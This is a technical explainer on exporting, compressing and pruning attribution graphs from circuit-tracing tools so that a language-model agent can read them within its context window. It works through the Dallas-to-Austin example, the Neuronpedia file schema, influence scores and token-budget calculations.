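# Serializing attribution graphs for language-model agents within context limits

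## What is an attribution graph, and why is it too large for an agent to read whole?

An attribution graph maps the computation that led a language model from one prompt to one output. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, internal components that were active while the model processed them, and the words that might come next. Each arrow has a number that measures how strongly the node at its start raised or lowered the value of the node at its end. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inside of neural networks in terms people can understand, use these graphs to form hypotheses about how a model arrived at an answer.

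*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) sets out the version of the method that most later work follows. Two months later, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced circuit-tracer, a free library for computing the graphs, and a browser interface for exploring them on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of language models. Computing a graph with circuit-tracer takes from seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Reading the graph takes a person an hour or more, which is why there is interest in giving that job to an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools along the way.

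Two language models are involved. The target model is the one whose computation the graph describes, and the reader is the model or agent that receives the graph and answers questions about it. The target model is often small and open, such as Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters. The reader can be any capable model, including one that has only run on other computers.

One prompt serves as the example throughout: "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the target model completes with "Austin".

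### Features and transcoders

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with a large set of artificial neurons. These neurons are poor units of explanation, since each one tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. This is probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

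A transcoder is a way around this. It is an auxiliary network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using only a few active units at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write the general form as two equations:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the input to the MLP layer and h̃′ is the approximation of its output. The function f keeps every entry of z at zero or above, and training pushes most entries to exactly zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and there are often at least 32 times as many features as h has dimensions. People interpret a feature by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely.

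Some features are harder to name than others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the Texas features active on the Dallas prompt responds to text about law and government in Texas, though only the Texas part matters here.

A per-layer transcoder reproduces the output of one MLP layer, while each feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones. The cross-layer design gives shorter chains because one feature can replace a series of near-copies in successive layers. However, it takes more compute to train, and its shortcuts may not match the target model's actual computation.

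### The replacement model and its four types of node

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. In the best case that Ameisen and colleagues report for their 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

For a single prompt, they therefore build a more exact copy, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, then hold fixed the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators that rescale activations in the normalisation steps. They also add back, at every layer and position, whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. It may still compute that output differently, so Ameisen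 and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

The attribution graph depicts this local replacement model using four types of node. Token nodes represent the tokens of the prompt. Each feature node represents a feature active at a particular position, so a feature active on both "Dallas" and "is" has two nodes. Logit nodes represent candidate next tokens (a logit is the score a model gives a candidate before it turns scores into probabilities). By default, circuit-tracer includes the ten most likely candidates, or fewer if fewer make up 95 percent of the probability.

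Error nodes hold the parts of MLP outputs that the transcoders missed. Nobody can say what these nodes represent, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. This is usually a minor problem, but sometimes it makes the graph unusable. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware in scrambled spelling, where nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes and they could not trace the origin of the refusal. A reader needs to know about error nodes because the right answer to a question is sometimes that the graph does not show it.

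### What an edge weight means

For two features, a source s and a target t, the edge weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is a linear weight: the change in the target's input for each unit of source activation. The linear weight adds up all the direct routes between the two, through attention heads and through the connections that carry information past a layer unchanged, but leaves out routes that run through another feature. Those appear in the graph as chains of edges.

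Suppose a Dallas feature has activation 6 and a linear weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature (the numbers are made up). The edge between them is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the Texas feature's other incoming edges are 2 and −1, its total input is 4, and it becomes active if 4 is above its threshold. The edges can be added this way only because the attention patterns and normalisation are fixed. If those changed with the activations, one feature's effect would depend on all the others, and no single number could represent it.

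Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model picked out that word, which is the interesting part. Newer variants try to show this as well. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that add a fifth type of node, for attention features, so far on one small model.

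### The Dallas graph

A model could complete the example prompt by recalling a memorised sentence, or by getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt, with "Fact:" in front, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the two steps. Dallas features activate Texas features, which together with features for "capital" activate features that promote the word "Austin". They also found edges that run directly from Dallas features to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

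Then they changed the features and watched the output. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but mostly didn't affect the ones for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues got the same switch from Austin to Sacramento in Gemma-2 (2B), so anyone with a modest graphics card can run the example.

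We can use this example to judge readers. When asked how the target model reached "Austin", a good reader reports both the Texas step and the shortcut. The example has a weakness, though, because any capable reader already knows that Dallas is in Texas and could report the Texas step without opening the graph.

### How people read a graph

A person reads the graph one node at a time. In the interface that circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia share, clicking a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. If the node is a feature, the interface also shows the passages on which it is most active. The person writes a short label, pins the node to a separate pane if it looks important, and moves on to one of its inputs. For the Dallas prompt, a natural approach is to start at the "Austin" logit and work backwards. The person groups features that play the same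 role into a supernode, which the interface treats as one box. By the end, the pane holds a small diagram. Neuronpedia lets the person test it by steering, which means setting the features in a box to chosen values and observing how the output changes.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. They cite Lindsey and colleagues, who make a slightly narrower claim that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting validation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a figure of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. These are the impressions of experienced users, and a newcomer would presumably be slower. The work may also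 yield no satisfying insight, since Lindsey and colleagues got it from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

They add that the raw graph data was of little use without a good interactive interface. So even experts explore a graph a few nodes at a time, deciding where to go next and looking up details as needed, rather than reading it whole.

### How large the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 88 active features per token position for the largest transcoder on their research model and 235 for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That many nodes is nearly manageable, but the number of edges is not, because any feature can affect any later-layer feature at the same or a later position. The number of features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, while the number of possible edges grows with the square of that length. Even short prompts can produce millions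 of edges. The PyPI page for one version of the *circuit-tracer* library lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, enough for about 28 million pairs.

Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider too much for a person to interpret at once.

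The size of an attribution graph depends heavily on how people prune it, as three graphs of Gemma-2 (2B) completing essentially the same eight-word Dallas prompt show. The graph in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) had 1,182 features after thresholding. Patel and colleagues used different transcoders and a much stricter threshold, and their graph had 42. The human-annotated version on Neuronpedia pins 21 features in five supernodes.

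### The problem for the reader

A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. This window has to hold the instructions, the graph, any tool results and the model's own reasoning. An edge written as text needs at least two node names and a weight, which might take roughly ten tokens. At that rate, a graph with ten million edges takes 100 million tokens, and a window of one million tokens would hold a hundredth of it. A pruned graph with 20,000 edges would fit in that window, since it takes 200,000 tokens, not counting descriptions of what the features mean.

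Even if a pruned graph fits in the context window, much of it is uninformative. Lindsey and colleagues note that a large share of active features and edges on any prompt do something obvious, such as marking that a sum is about numbers, and the reader has to find the few that explain the answer. How well language models do this was an open question when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by several laboratories.

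Pruning a graph more heavily makes its text shorter and easier to read well, but risks removing information needed to answer the question. Patel and colleagues tried 100 prompts of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. For one prompt, the pruned graph contained no feature for the middle step. A reader given that graph could still name the right state or country from general knowledge, and the answer would look like a finding from the graph.

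Several choices affect that balance. A designer can prune the graph more or less severely, give each feature a label (a short description in ordinary language) so that the reader sees "Texas" instead of an index number, and group features into supernodes so that five boxes replace twenty nodes. The designer also has to choose a serialization, a written form such as JSON (a common text format for structured data) or a plain list of edges. Some forms use many more tokens than others for the same content. Finally, the reader can receive everything at once, in a full dump, or start from a small piece and ask for more through expansion calls, much as a person explores a graph with a mouse. Each call returns a part of the graph, such as the strongest inputs of one node.

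## What does the exported graph file contain, and how many tokens does it take?

Designers usually start from the JSON file that Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library writes and Neuronpedia displays. The library can save the complete graph in a binary file, and a separate function prunes the graph and writes the JSON. The JSON file therefore contains only the nodes and edges left after pruning, and anyone who wants the others needs the complete graph.

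Neuronpedia based its graph file format on Anthropic's original files and published it as a schema, a formal list of the fields that a file must or may contain (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The format is for drawing a graph in a browser. Much of the file's content is useless to a reader, and some of the information a reader needs is in other files.

### The four parts of the file

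The schema, in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, has four required parts: `metadata`, `qParams`, `nodes` and `links`.

`metadata` holds the prompt, the list of its tokens, a name for the graph and a `scan` field that identifies the target model. It can also hold the settings for computing and pruning the graph. A reader needs the token list because each node's position is an index into it. The pruning settings are worth passing on too, since they take few tokens and let the reader know that a feature missing from the file may still have been active.

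`qParams` stores the display state: which nodes a person pinned, how they grouped them into supernodes and which node they clicked. The interface also keeps this information in the page's URL. The URL that Hanna and colleagues give for their Dallas graph lists 26 pinned nodes: 22 feature nodes, the tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and the "Austin" logit. Nineteen of the feature nodes are grouped into five supernodes, each written as a name followed by node ids. The "Texas" supernode has six ids. A designer who wants to test whether a reader can find the Texas step should delete `qParams` first, because it contains the answer.

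The graph itself is in `nodes` and `links`. Here is one entry of each kind, with ids from the Dallas graph and the schema's sample values for influence, activation and weight:

```
{"node_id": "21_5943_10", "feature": 17793573, "layer": "21",
 "ctx_idx": 10, "feature_type": "cross layer transcoder",
 "jsNodeId": "21_5943-0", "clerp": "",
 "influence": 0.48267510532333825, "activation": 9.449039459228516}

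{"source": "20_15589_9", "target": "21_5943_10", "weight": 12.964216232299805}
```

A feature's node id consists of its layer, its number within that layer and its token position. So `21_5943_10` is feature 5943 of layer 21 at position 10, the word "is", and `20_15589_9` is a Texas feature on the word "Dallas". (This graph has "Fact:" in front of the prompt, and position 0 is a marker for the start of the text.)

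| Node field | What it holds | Does a reader need it? |
|---|---|---|
| `node_id` | Layer, feature number and position | Yes, because links refer to it |
| `feature` | Feature number, sometimes combined with the layer | Only to find feature files |
| `layer`, `ctx_idx` | Layer and token position | Not if `node_id` contains them |
| `feature_type` | Feature, error node, token or logit | Yes |
| `jsNodeId` | An id for the browser interface | No |
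| `clerp` | The label | Yes |
| `influence` | A value for pruning | Yes, after conversion |
| `activation` | How active the feature is on this prompt | For some questions |

Neuronpedia uses `activation` only to mark a point on a histogram, but a reader can also divide a link's weight by the activation of its source to get the linear weight between the two features. The activation also shows a feature's normal value on this prompt, which helps in choosing a steering value. It does not indicate how important a feature is. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) found almost no correlation between activation and influence (r = 0.02).

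The schema has no field for the probability of a candidate next token. Unless a logit node's label includes the probability, a reader cannot tell from the file whether the target model gave "Austin" a probability near 1 or one barely above the next candidate's.

### Labels and feature files

Every node must have a `clerp` field for its label, but Neuronpedia's validator accepts an empty string. Labels are often empty because a local installation of circuit-tracer does not supply descriptions, whereas Neuronpedia has descriptions written by language models and shows them next to the graph. A later Neuronpedia update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, added a download option called "Download Graph JSON + Labels". Without the labels, a reader may get several hundred nodes identified only by number.

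The evidence for what a feature means is in separate files, one for each feature. Each file has passages of text, grouped by how strongly the feature responds to them, with the feature's activation on every token. It can also list the top and bottom logits, the output tokens that the feature makes more and less likely. An entry in the graph's `metadata` shows where to find these files by giving either a server address or the name of a source set, Neuronpedia's term for one collection of features.

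The source set matters because "layer 21, feature 5943" refers to a different feature in each set of transcoders, and Neuronpedia offers two sets for Gemma-2 (2B). Lin reports that in the Gemma Scope set, this feature's top logits are all cities. That fits the Dallas graph, where the annotators put the node with the same numbers in a supernode called "capital cities / say a capital city". A reader given only the sample entry above could not tell that the feature relates to cities.

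Putting all the feature files in the context window takes many tokens. Patel and colleagues gave a language model five passages for each feature, plus the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. Labelling and grouping a graph of about 585 features this way took 728,000 input tokens, or roughly 1,200 per feature. At that rate, 400 features would take nearly 500,000 tokens, not counting the graph's links. A short label takes perhaps five tokens, so it makes sense to include labels for all nodes and let the reader look up the files for a few.

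### Feature numbers that include the layer

Each layer has its own feature 3829, so a system that identifies features by a single number needs a way to tell them apart. Neuronpedia uses Cantor pairing, a formula that turns two whole numbers into one without ever giving the same result for two different pairs. For layer L and feature f, it is

n = (L + f)(L + f + 1) / 2 + f

For feature 3829 of layer 8, this gives 3837 × 3838 / 2 + 3829 = 7,367,032. Reversing it requires the largest whole number w for which w(w + 1)/2 is no greater than n. Then f = n − w(w + 1)/2 and L = w − f.

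Neuronpedia requires paired numbers for graphs that use its own feature pages, but people who host their own feature files can number them differently. Neuronpedia's documentation contains examples of both. The sample node `0_253_1` has the plain number 253 in its `feature` field (the paired number would be 32,384). The sample feature file, 781859.json, is named with the paired number for layer 15, feature 1234.

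The mistake is usually easy to notice because a number in the millions is too large to be a feature index. But feature 100 of layer 3 becomes 5,456, which looks like an ordinary index, and a reader that looked it up would get the description of an unrelated feature. The same mistake can affect steering. A circuit-tracer instruction to change a feature takes the layer, the position and the plain feature number, in that order, so the example by Hanna and colleagues that sets feature 3829 of layer 8 at position 3 to a value of 5 is `(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)`. The node id would be `8_3829_3`, with the feature number before the position. The safest approach is to take the feature number from the node id and leave the `feature` field out of what the reader sees.

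### Why a low influence value probably means an important node

A node's influence is its estimated share in producing the output, counted over all direct and indirect paths. In the `influence` field, however, a higher number probably means a less important node.

Neuronpedia describes the field as the value its interface uses to prune the graph while a person views it. Pruning keeps the smallest set of nodes that together reach a chosen share of the total influence, such as 0.8. A simple way to do this in a browser is to sort the nodes beforehand from most to least influential and store a running total with each one. If the first three nodes have shares of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, their stored values are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50. The interface then only has to hide nodes whose value is above the threshold.

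The schema's sample value, 0.48, also suggests a running total, because as a share it would mean that a single feature in the first layer accounts for almost half of the output. A designer should still check the calculation in the library's `graph.py`. A quick test is to sum the values in the exported file, since shares add up to at most 1, while running totals for several hundred nodes add up to far more.

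Misreading this field would make many answers wrong. For example, a reader asked for the ten most influential features would, if it sorted the field from high to low, list the ten that only just survived pruning. It is better to convert the values before the reader sees them. Sorting them from low to high gives each node's rank, and subtracting each value from the next gives each node's share of the influence. The shares are slightly too high wherever pruning removed a node in between, so the rank is more reliable.

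### Optional fields for attention

Graphs that trace attention have additional fields. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes new attention nodes, called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention) nodes, and a list of the features that made each one attend from one position to another. Ordinary attribution graphs lack this information.

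The file stores the list in the attention node's `qk_tracing_results` field. The list contains individual features and pairs of features, each with a number for its contribution. Pruning may have removed some of these features from the graph, so the file keeps their descriptions in a separate section, `qk_only_nodes`. A script that looks for ids only in `nodes` will not find them. The attention features also have their own source set, so a reader has to look them up separately from the transcoder features.

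### How many tokens the file takes

Suppose that a pruned graph has 400 nodes and 20,000 links, and that a node takes 100 tokens and a link 35. The total is

400 × 100 + 20,000 × 35 = 40,000 + 700,000 = 740,000 tokens

Links account for 95 percent of the exported graph file. The file would fit in a one-million-token context window, but it would leave little room for anything else.

The assumed token counts are realistic. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ in how they treat numbers. Counted by hand, the sample node above, which has no label, takes about 87 tokens and the sample link 34 with a tokenizer that groups up to three digits together. With one token per digit, the link takes about 53, and 20,000 such links take over a million. To get an exact count, a designer has to run the file through the tokenizer of the model that will read it.

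The size of the graph is less certain. The closest published figures come from *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image-generation model and keeps 80 percent of node influence and 98 percent of edge influence, the same as circuit-tracer's defaults. Its graphs average 337 nodes and 20,713 edges for targets in the part of the model that processes the image, and 473 nodes and 55,381 edges for targets in the part that processes text. A graph of the second size would take nearly 2 million tokens at the token counts assumed here.

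Graphs of language models can also be larger than the example. Patel and colleagues got about 585 features per graph for Gemma-2 (2B), even at a node threshold of 0.7, which is stricter than the default of 0.8. If about a quarter of all possible pairs of nodes were linked, as in the example, a graph with 585 nodes would have about 43,000 links and take 1.6 million tokens. The estimate of 740,000 tokens is therefore better taken as a typical order of magnitude than as an upper limit.

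### What can be saved without losing information

Most of a link's tokens are avoidable, since field names, long ids and unneeded digits make up nearly all of the sample link. The table shows what each change saves, again counted by hand. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Form of the link | Tokens, up to three digits at a time | Tokens, one digit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| As in the sample | 34 | 53 |
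| No spaces | 29 | 48 |
| Weight rounded to 12.96 | 25 | 35 |
| Nodes numbered from 1 to 400 | 15 | 20 |

Removing spaces saves more if the file is indented, with every field on its own line. Rounding to four significant digits changes a weight by at most 0.05 percent, which is too little to affect an explanation. The rounding should use significant digits because a fixed number of decimal places would turn small weights into zeros.

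Replacing node ids with short numbers saves the most tokens. Each node then needs its original id only once, in its own entry, so that the reader can still look up the feature or steer it. Any supernodes and attention fields that the designer keeps must use the same numbers.

A script can also shorten node entries by deleting `layer`, `ctx_idx`, `feature` and `jsNodeId`, which mostly repeat what is in the node id, and by replacing phrases such as "cross layer transcoder" with a single letter. Since the schema accepts any string as a node id, the script should first check that the ids have the expected form. A node then takes about 40 tokens, including a short label.

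Together, these changes reduce the example from 740,000 tokens to about 316,000 (20,000 links at 15 tokens each and 400 nodes at 40). Links still account for 95 percent of that total, so any further large reduction has to come from shorter links or fewer of them. Writing each link as a list of three values, without field names, would reduce it to about 9 tokens. Neither version follows Neuronpedia's schema, which requires the deleted node fields and accepts only strings as ids, so a designer who also wants to display the graph has to keep the original file.

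## How is a graph pruned to fit a token budget, and what is lost?

Pruning starts with the nodes, because removing a node also removes its edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the pruning algorithm in an appendix, and the circuit-tracer library also uses it. The algorithm scores every node by its influence, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then does much the same for the edges between them.

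### How the algorithm scores nodes

An edge weight covers only a direct effect, but a Dallas feature may matter mainly because it activates a Texas feature. The score therefore has to count chains of edges as well. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights of each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to one. This gives a matrix A, where the entry in row t and column s is the share of node t's input that comes from node s.
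3. Add up the paths of all lengths. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. The sum is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, so a single matrix inversion is enough.
4. Average the rows of B that belong to the logit nodes, giving each row a weight equal to the probability of that next token. A node's entry in the result is its influence.

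The last step of the published pseudocode multiplies B by the probabilities in an order that picks out the logits' columns instead of their rows. Those columns contain only zeros because logits have no outgoing edges, so anyone who copies the pseudocode should check this step.

Here is the graph for the Dallas prompt, cut down to five nodes and with made-up weights. F1 is a Texas feature, F2 lowers the score of "Austin", and F3 is a Dallas feature. "Austin" is the only candidate next token, with a probability of 1.

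| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (Texas) → "Austin" | 6 | 0.60 |
| F2 (against "Austin") → "Austin" | −3 | 0.30 |
| F3 (Dallas) → "Austin" | 1 | 0.10 |
| Token "Dallas" → F1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| F3 → F1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Token "Dallas" → F2 | only input | 1.00 |
| Token "Dallas" → F3 | only input | 1.00 |

F1 and F2 affect "Austin" only directly, so their influences are 0.60 and 0.30. F3, the Dallas feature, has a direct influence of 0.10 and an indirect influence through F1 of 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, for a total of 0.25. A ranking by direct edges would miss more than half of that total.

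The three influences add up to 1.15, because the part of F3's effect that runs through F1 counts toward both features. The node threshold applies to shares of this total. Counting only features, F1 accounts for 52 percent, and F1 and F2 together account for 78 percent. A threshold of 0.7 therefore keeps F1 and F2, while 0.8 keeps all three.

F2 ranks above the Dallas feature even though it works against the answer, because the first step discards its minus sign. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero. F2 would then have no influence, and a threshold of 0.8 would keep the Texas and Dallas features. That suits a reader who only has to explain what supported "Austin", but it hides whatever opposed that answer. In either case, the designer should use the scores only to choose nodes and edges, and should write out the original signed weights, because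 the matrix that the pseudocode returns contains unsigned shares.

### How the algorithm prunes edges, and the default settings

After choosing the nodes, the algorithm rescales each remaining node's inputs so they again sum to one and recalculates the influences. It then scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target node's input by the target's influence. A logit's influence would be zero, so the algorithm uses its probability instead.

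If all three features stay in the example, the seven edges have scores of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The lowest-scoring edge runs directly from the Dallas feature to "Austin", bypassing Texas. The other six edges make up 95.3 percent of the total score, so an edge threshold of 0.95 removes the direct edge and a threshold of 0.98 keeps it.

Edge thresholds of 0.98 and 0.95 are both in common use. Hanna and colleagues set the library's defaults to 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, but the example call in their paper uses 0.95 for edges. Ameisen and colleagues also use 0.8 and 0.98, and say they picked the values by hand and that the choice is arbitrary.

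The same threshold can give different graphs in different programs. The example above counted only features, whereas the pseudocode adds up the influence of all nodes, including tokens and error nodes. The token "Dallas" has an influence of 1, which raises the total to 2.15. The token, F1 and F2 are then enough to reach a threshold of 0.8, so the Dallas feature is pruned.

Programs can also differ on whether they keep the node that takes the running total past the threshold. The pseudocode drops it, which in the example would remove F2 as well. This choice hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes. The rule would also remove the logits, which rank last because their influence is zero, so an implementation has to exempt them. It makes sense to exempt the tokens too, since there are few of them and the reader needs them to follow the graph back to the prompt.

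The library's third setting, the limit of 7,500 feature nodes, applies earlier, while the library computes the graph. Hanna and colleagues explain that without it, long prompts would slow the computation and make the matrix too large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same limit on the grounds that the remaining features are unlikely to be important. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe choosing which features to include by tracing back from the logits, then repeatedly from the features with the most influence so far, and stopping at a set number.

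A test in *DifFRACT* suggests that such a limit reduces the graph's accuracy only slightly, at least in an image-generation model. Raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 traced nodes increased the rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.69 between the graph and the effects of switching off features. The pruned graphs roughly doubled in size, from 317 to 652 nodes. However, a feature beyond the limit has no traced inputs, and changing the node threshold cannot recover them.

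Pruning at the default thresholds cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with a score called completeness.

### Completeness and replacement

To measure what pruning costs, Ameisen and colleagues treat pruned nodes as error nodes, since a trace stops at either. They then calculate two scores, for which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), a study of attribution across whole conversations, gives short definitions:

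- Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. Nodes with more influence on the logits count for more.
- Replacement is the share of the paths from tokens to logits that run entirely through features.

Suppose that a threshold of 0.7 has removed F3 from the example. "Austin" now gets 0.90 of its input from known nodes, F1 gets 0.75 and F2 gets all of it. With weights of 1, 0.60 and 0.30 for the three nodes, completeness is

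(1 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 1) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.30) = 0.87

The replacement score is 0.75 because a quarter of the path strength from "Dallas" to "Austin" ran through F3. A program that deleted F3 and recalculated the scores would report 1 for both scores, because the remaining shares would again add up to one. The program should therefore still count pruned nodes as errors when it calculates the scores.

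Replacement is the stricter score because one error on a path disqualifies the whole path. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got almost the same completeness with cross-layer transcoders (0.80) as with per-layer ones (0.78), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, respectively. Per-layer transcoders produce longer chains, which have more places for an error to enter. A low replacement score may therefore come from the transcoders, so a designer has to compare the scores before and after pruning to see how much pruning lowered them.

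Birardi and Paulo scored two selections of features from Gemma-2 (2B) for the real Dallas prompt. The 21 features that people pinned on Neuronpedia have a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, while an automatic selection of 458 features has scores of 0.83 and 0.53. A small, readable graph can therefore account for most of the direct input to its own nodes and still leave out most of the paths from the prompt to the answer.

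### Fitting the graph to a token budget

A node threshold sets how much influence stays in the graph, but the length of the text depends on how many nodes share that influence. Patel and colleagues, who had a language model group the features, kept 40 to 80 features at a threshold of 0.4 and about 585 at 0.7. Ameisen and colleagues, using a different model and different transcoders, kept only 27 nodes at 0.7 on one prompt.

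Small differences in the number of nodes have a large effect on the text, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes. In the compact form from the previous section, a node takes about 40 tokens and a link about 15. If a quarter of all pairs are linked, a graph with n nodes has about n²/8 links and takes

40n + 1.875n² tokens

By this estimate, 60 nodes take about 9,000 tokens and 585 nodes take about 665,000. The table lists the estimates for the four graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for one acronym prompt.

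| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 114,000 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 41,000 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 | 8,000 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 2,400 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 saves about 73,000 tokens and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 saves under 6,000 tokens and reduces completeness by 0.12. Once a graph fits comfortably within the budget, there is little reason to prune it further to save tokens.

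A designer can therefore set the budget first and search for the highest threshold that meets it. Since the threshold only matters where it adds or removes a node, it is simplest to search over the number of nodes:

```
low, high = 0, len(ranking)
while low < high:
    k = (low + high + 1) // 2
    text = write_graph(prune_edges(ranking[:k]))
    if count_tokens(text) <= budget:
        low = k
    else:
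        high = k - 1
```

`ranking` lists the feature and error nodes from most to least influential, and the script always adds the tokens and logits. Each round tries the middle of the remaining range, so a graph with 1,182 features, like the one Birardi and Paulo made for the Dallas prompt, takes at most 11 rounds. At the end, `low` is the number of nodes, and the share of influence those nodes hold is the threshold to report.

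For a budget of 100,000 tokens, the formula gives about 220 nodes and 6,050 links. The script should still count the tokens in the serialized text, since the remaining nodes may have more links among them than the formula assumes. The resulting node count can also be slightly too low, because edge pruning is rerun for each node count and a slightly larger graph occasionally has fewer links. Trying a few larger counts at the end can correct this.

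Features can be labeled after the search is over. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, argue for pruning before describing features, because more features take more work to describe. During the search, a placeholder of typical length can stand in for each label.

Lowering the edge threshold also saves tokens. If this halved the number of links, the same 100,000 tokens would hold about 305 nodes instead of 220. The extra nodes are worth the lost links when the question is which concepts were active. But links matter more for explaining how the target model got from Dallas to Austin, and the shortcut may be among the first removed.

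Tracing fewer output tokens can also shrink the graph without lowering the threshold. By default, the graph covers up to ten candidate next tokens. In Birardi and Paulo's Dallas graph, "Austin" had a probability of only 0.301, so part of the budget goes to features that promote other words. Hanna and colleagues' library can trace a single logit, or the difference between two, which suits a question such as why the model preferred "Austin" to "Dallas".

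Another option is to merge the nodes of a feature that is active at several positions. In *DifFRACT*, this reduced the number of nodes about twelvefold for targets in the image part of the model and sixfold for targets in the text part. A short prompt like the Dallas one has fewer positions to merge, so merging would probably shrink its graph less. Merging also adds up effects that may cancel, so a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another ends up with a weak edge. *DifFRACT* therefore merges positions only after tracing the graph, and records where each feature was active.

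### Does influence pick out the right features?

There is good evidence for pruning by influence. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by direct edge weights and then activation. For effects of one feature on another, the graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

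The most influential features are not always the ones that determine the answer. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2 (2B) answer "Austin" to prompts about 49 other states by suppressing features of the original state and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 of the 49 states when they chose features by concept, but for at most 6 when they chose by influence alone, even with about 100 features at a time. This is probably because many influential features are used to answer any question about capitals, such as those that prepare the model to name a city.

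Chen and colleagues use a ranking that avoids this problem. They run the target model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version, and score each feature by how much its activation changes and how much that change should affect the output. If the corrupted version of the Dallas prompt mentioned Oakland, a "capital" feature that was equally active on both prompts would score zero. The budget would then go to features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, but the reader could no longer explain why the model named a capital at all.

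They also keep a fixed number of nodes instead of a share of influence, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When only the selected features were active, Gemma-2 (2B) kept on average 29 percent of its preference for the right name with 50 nodes, 39 percent with 100 and 55 percent with 200. Results varied widely between prompts. Random selection needed about 4,000 active features to match 100 well-chosen ones, so most of what pruning removes is unimportant for the task. But nearly half of the behaviour was still lost with 200 nodes, and keeping 80 percent of influence may not keep 80 percent of behaviour.

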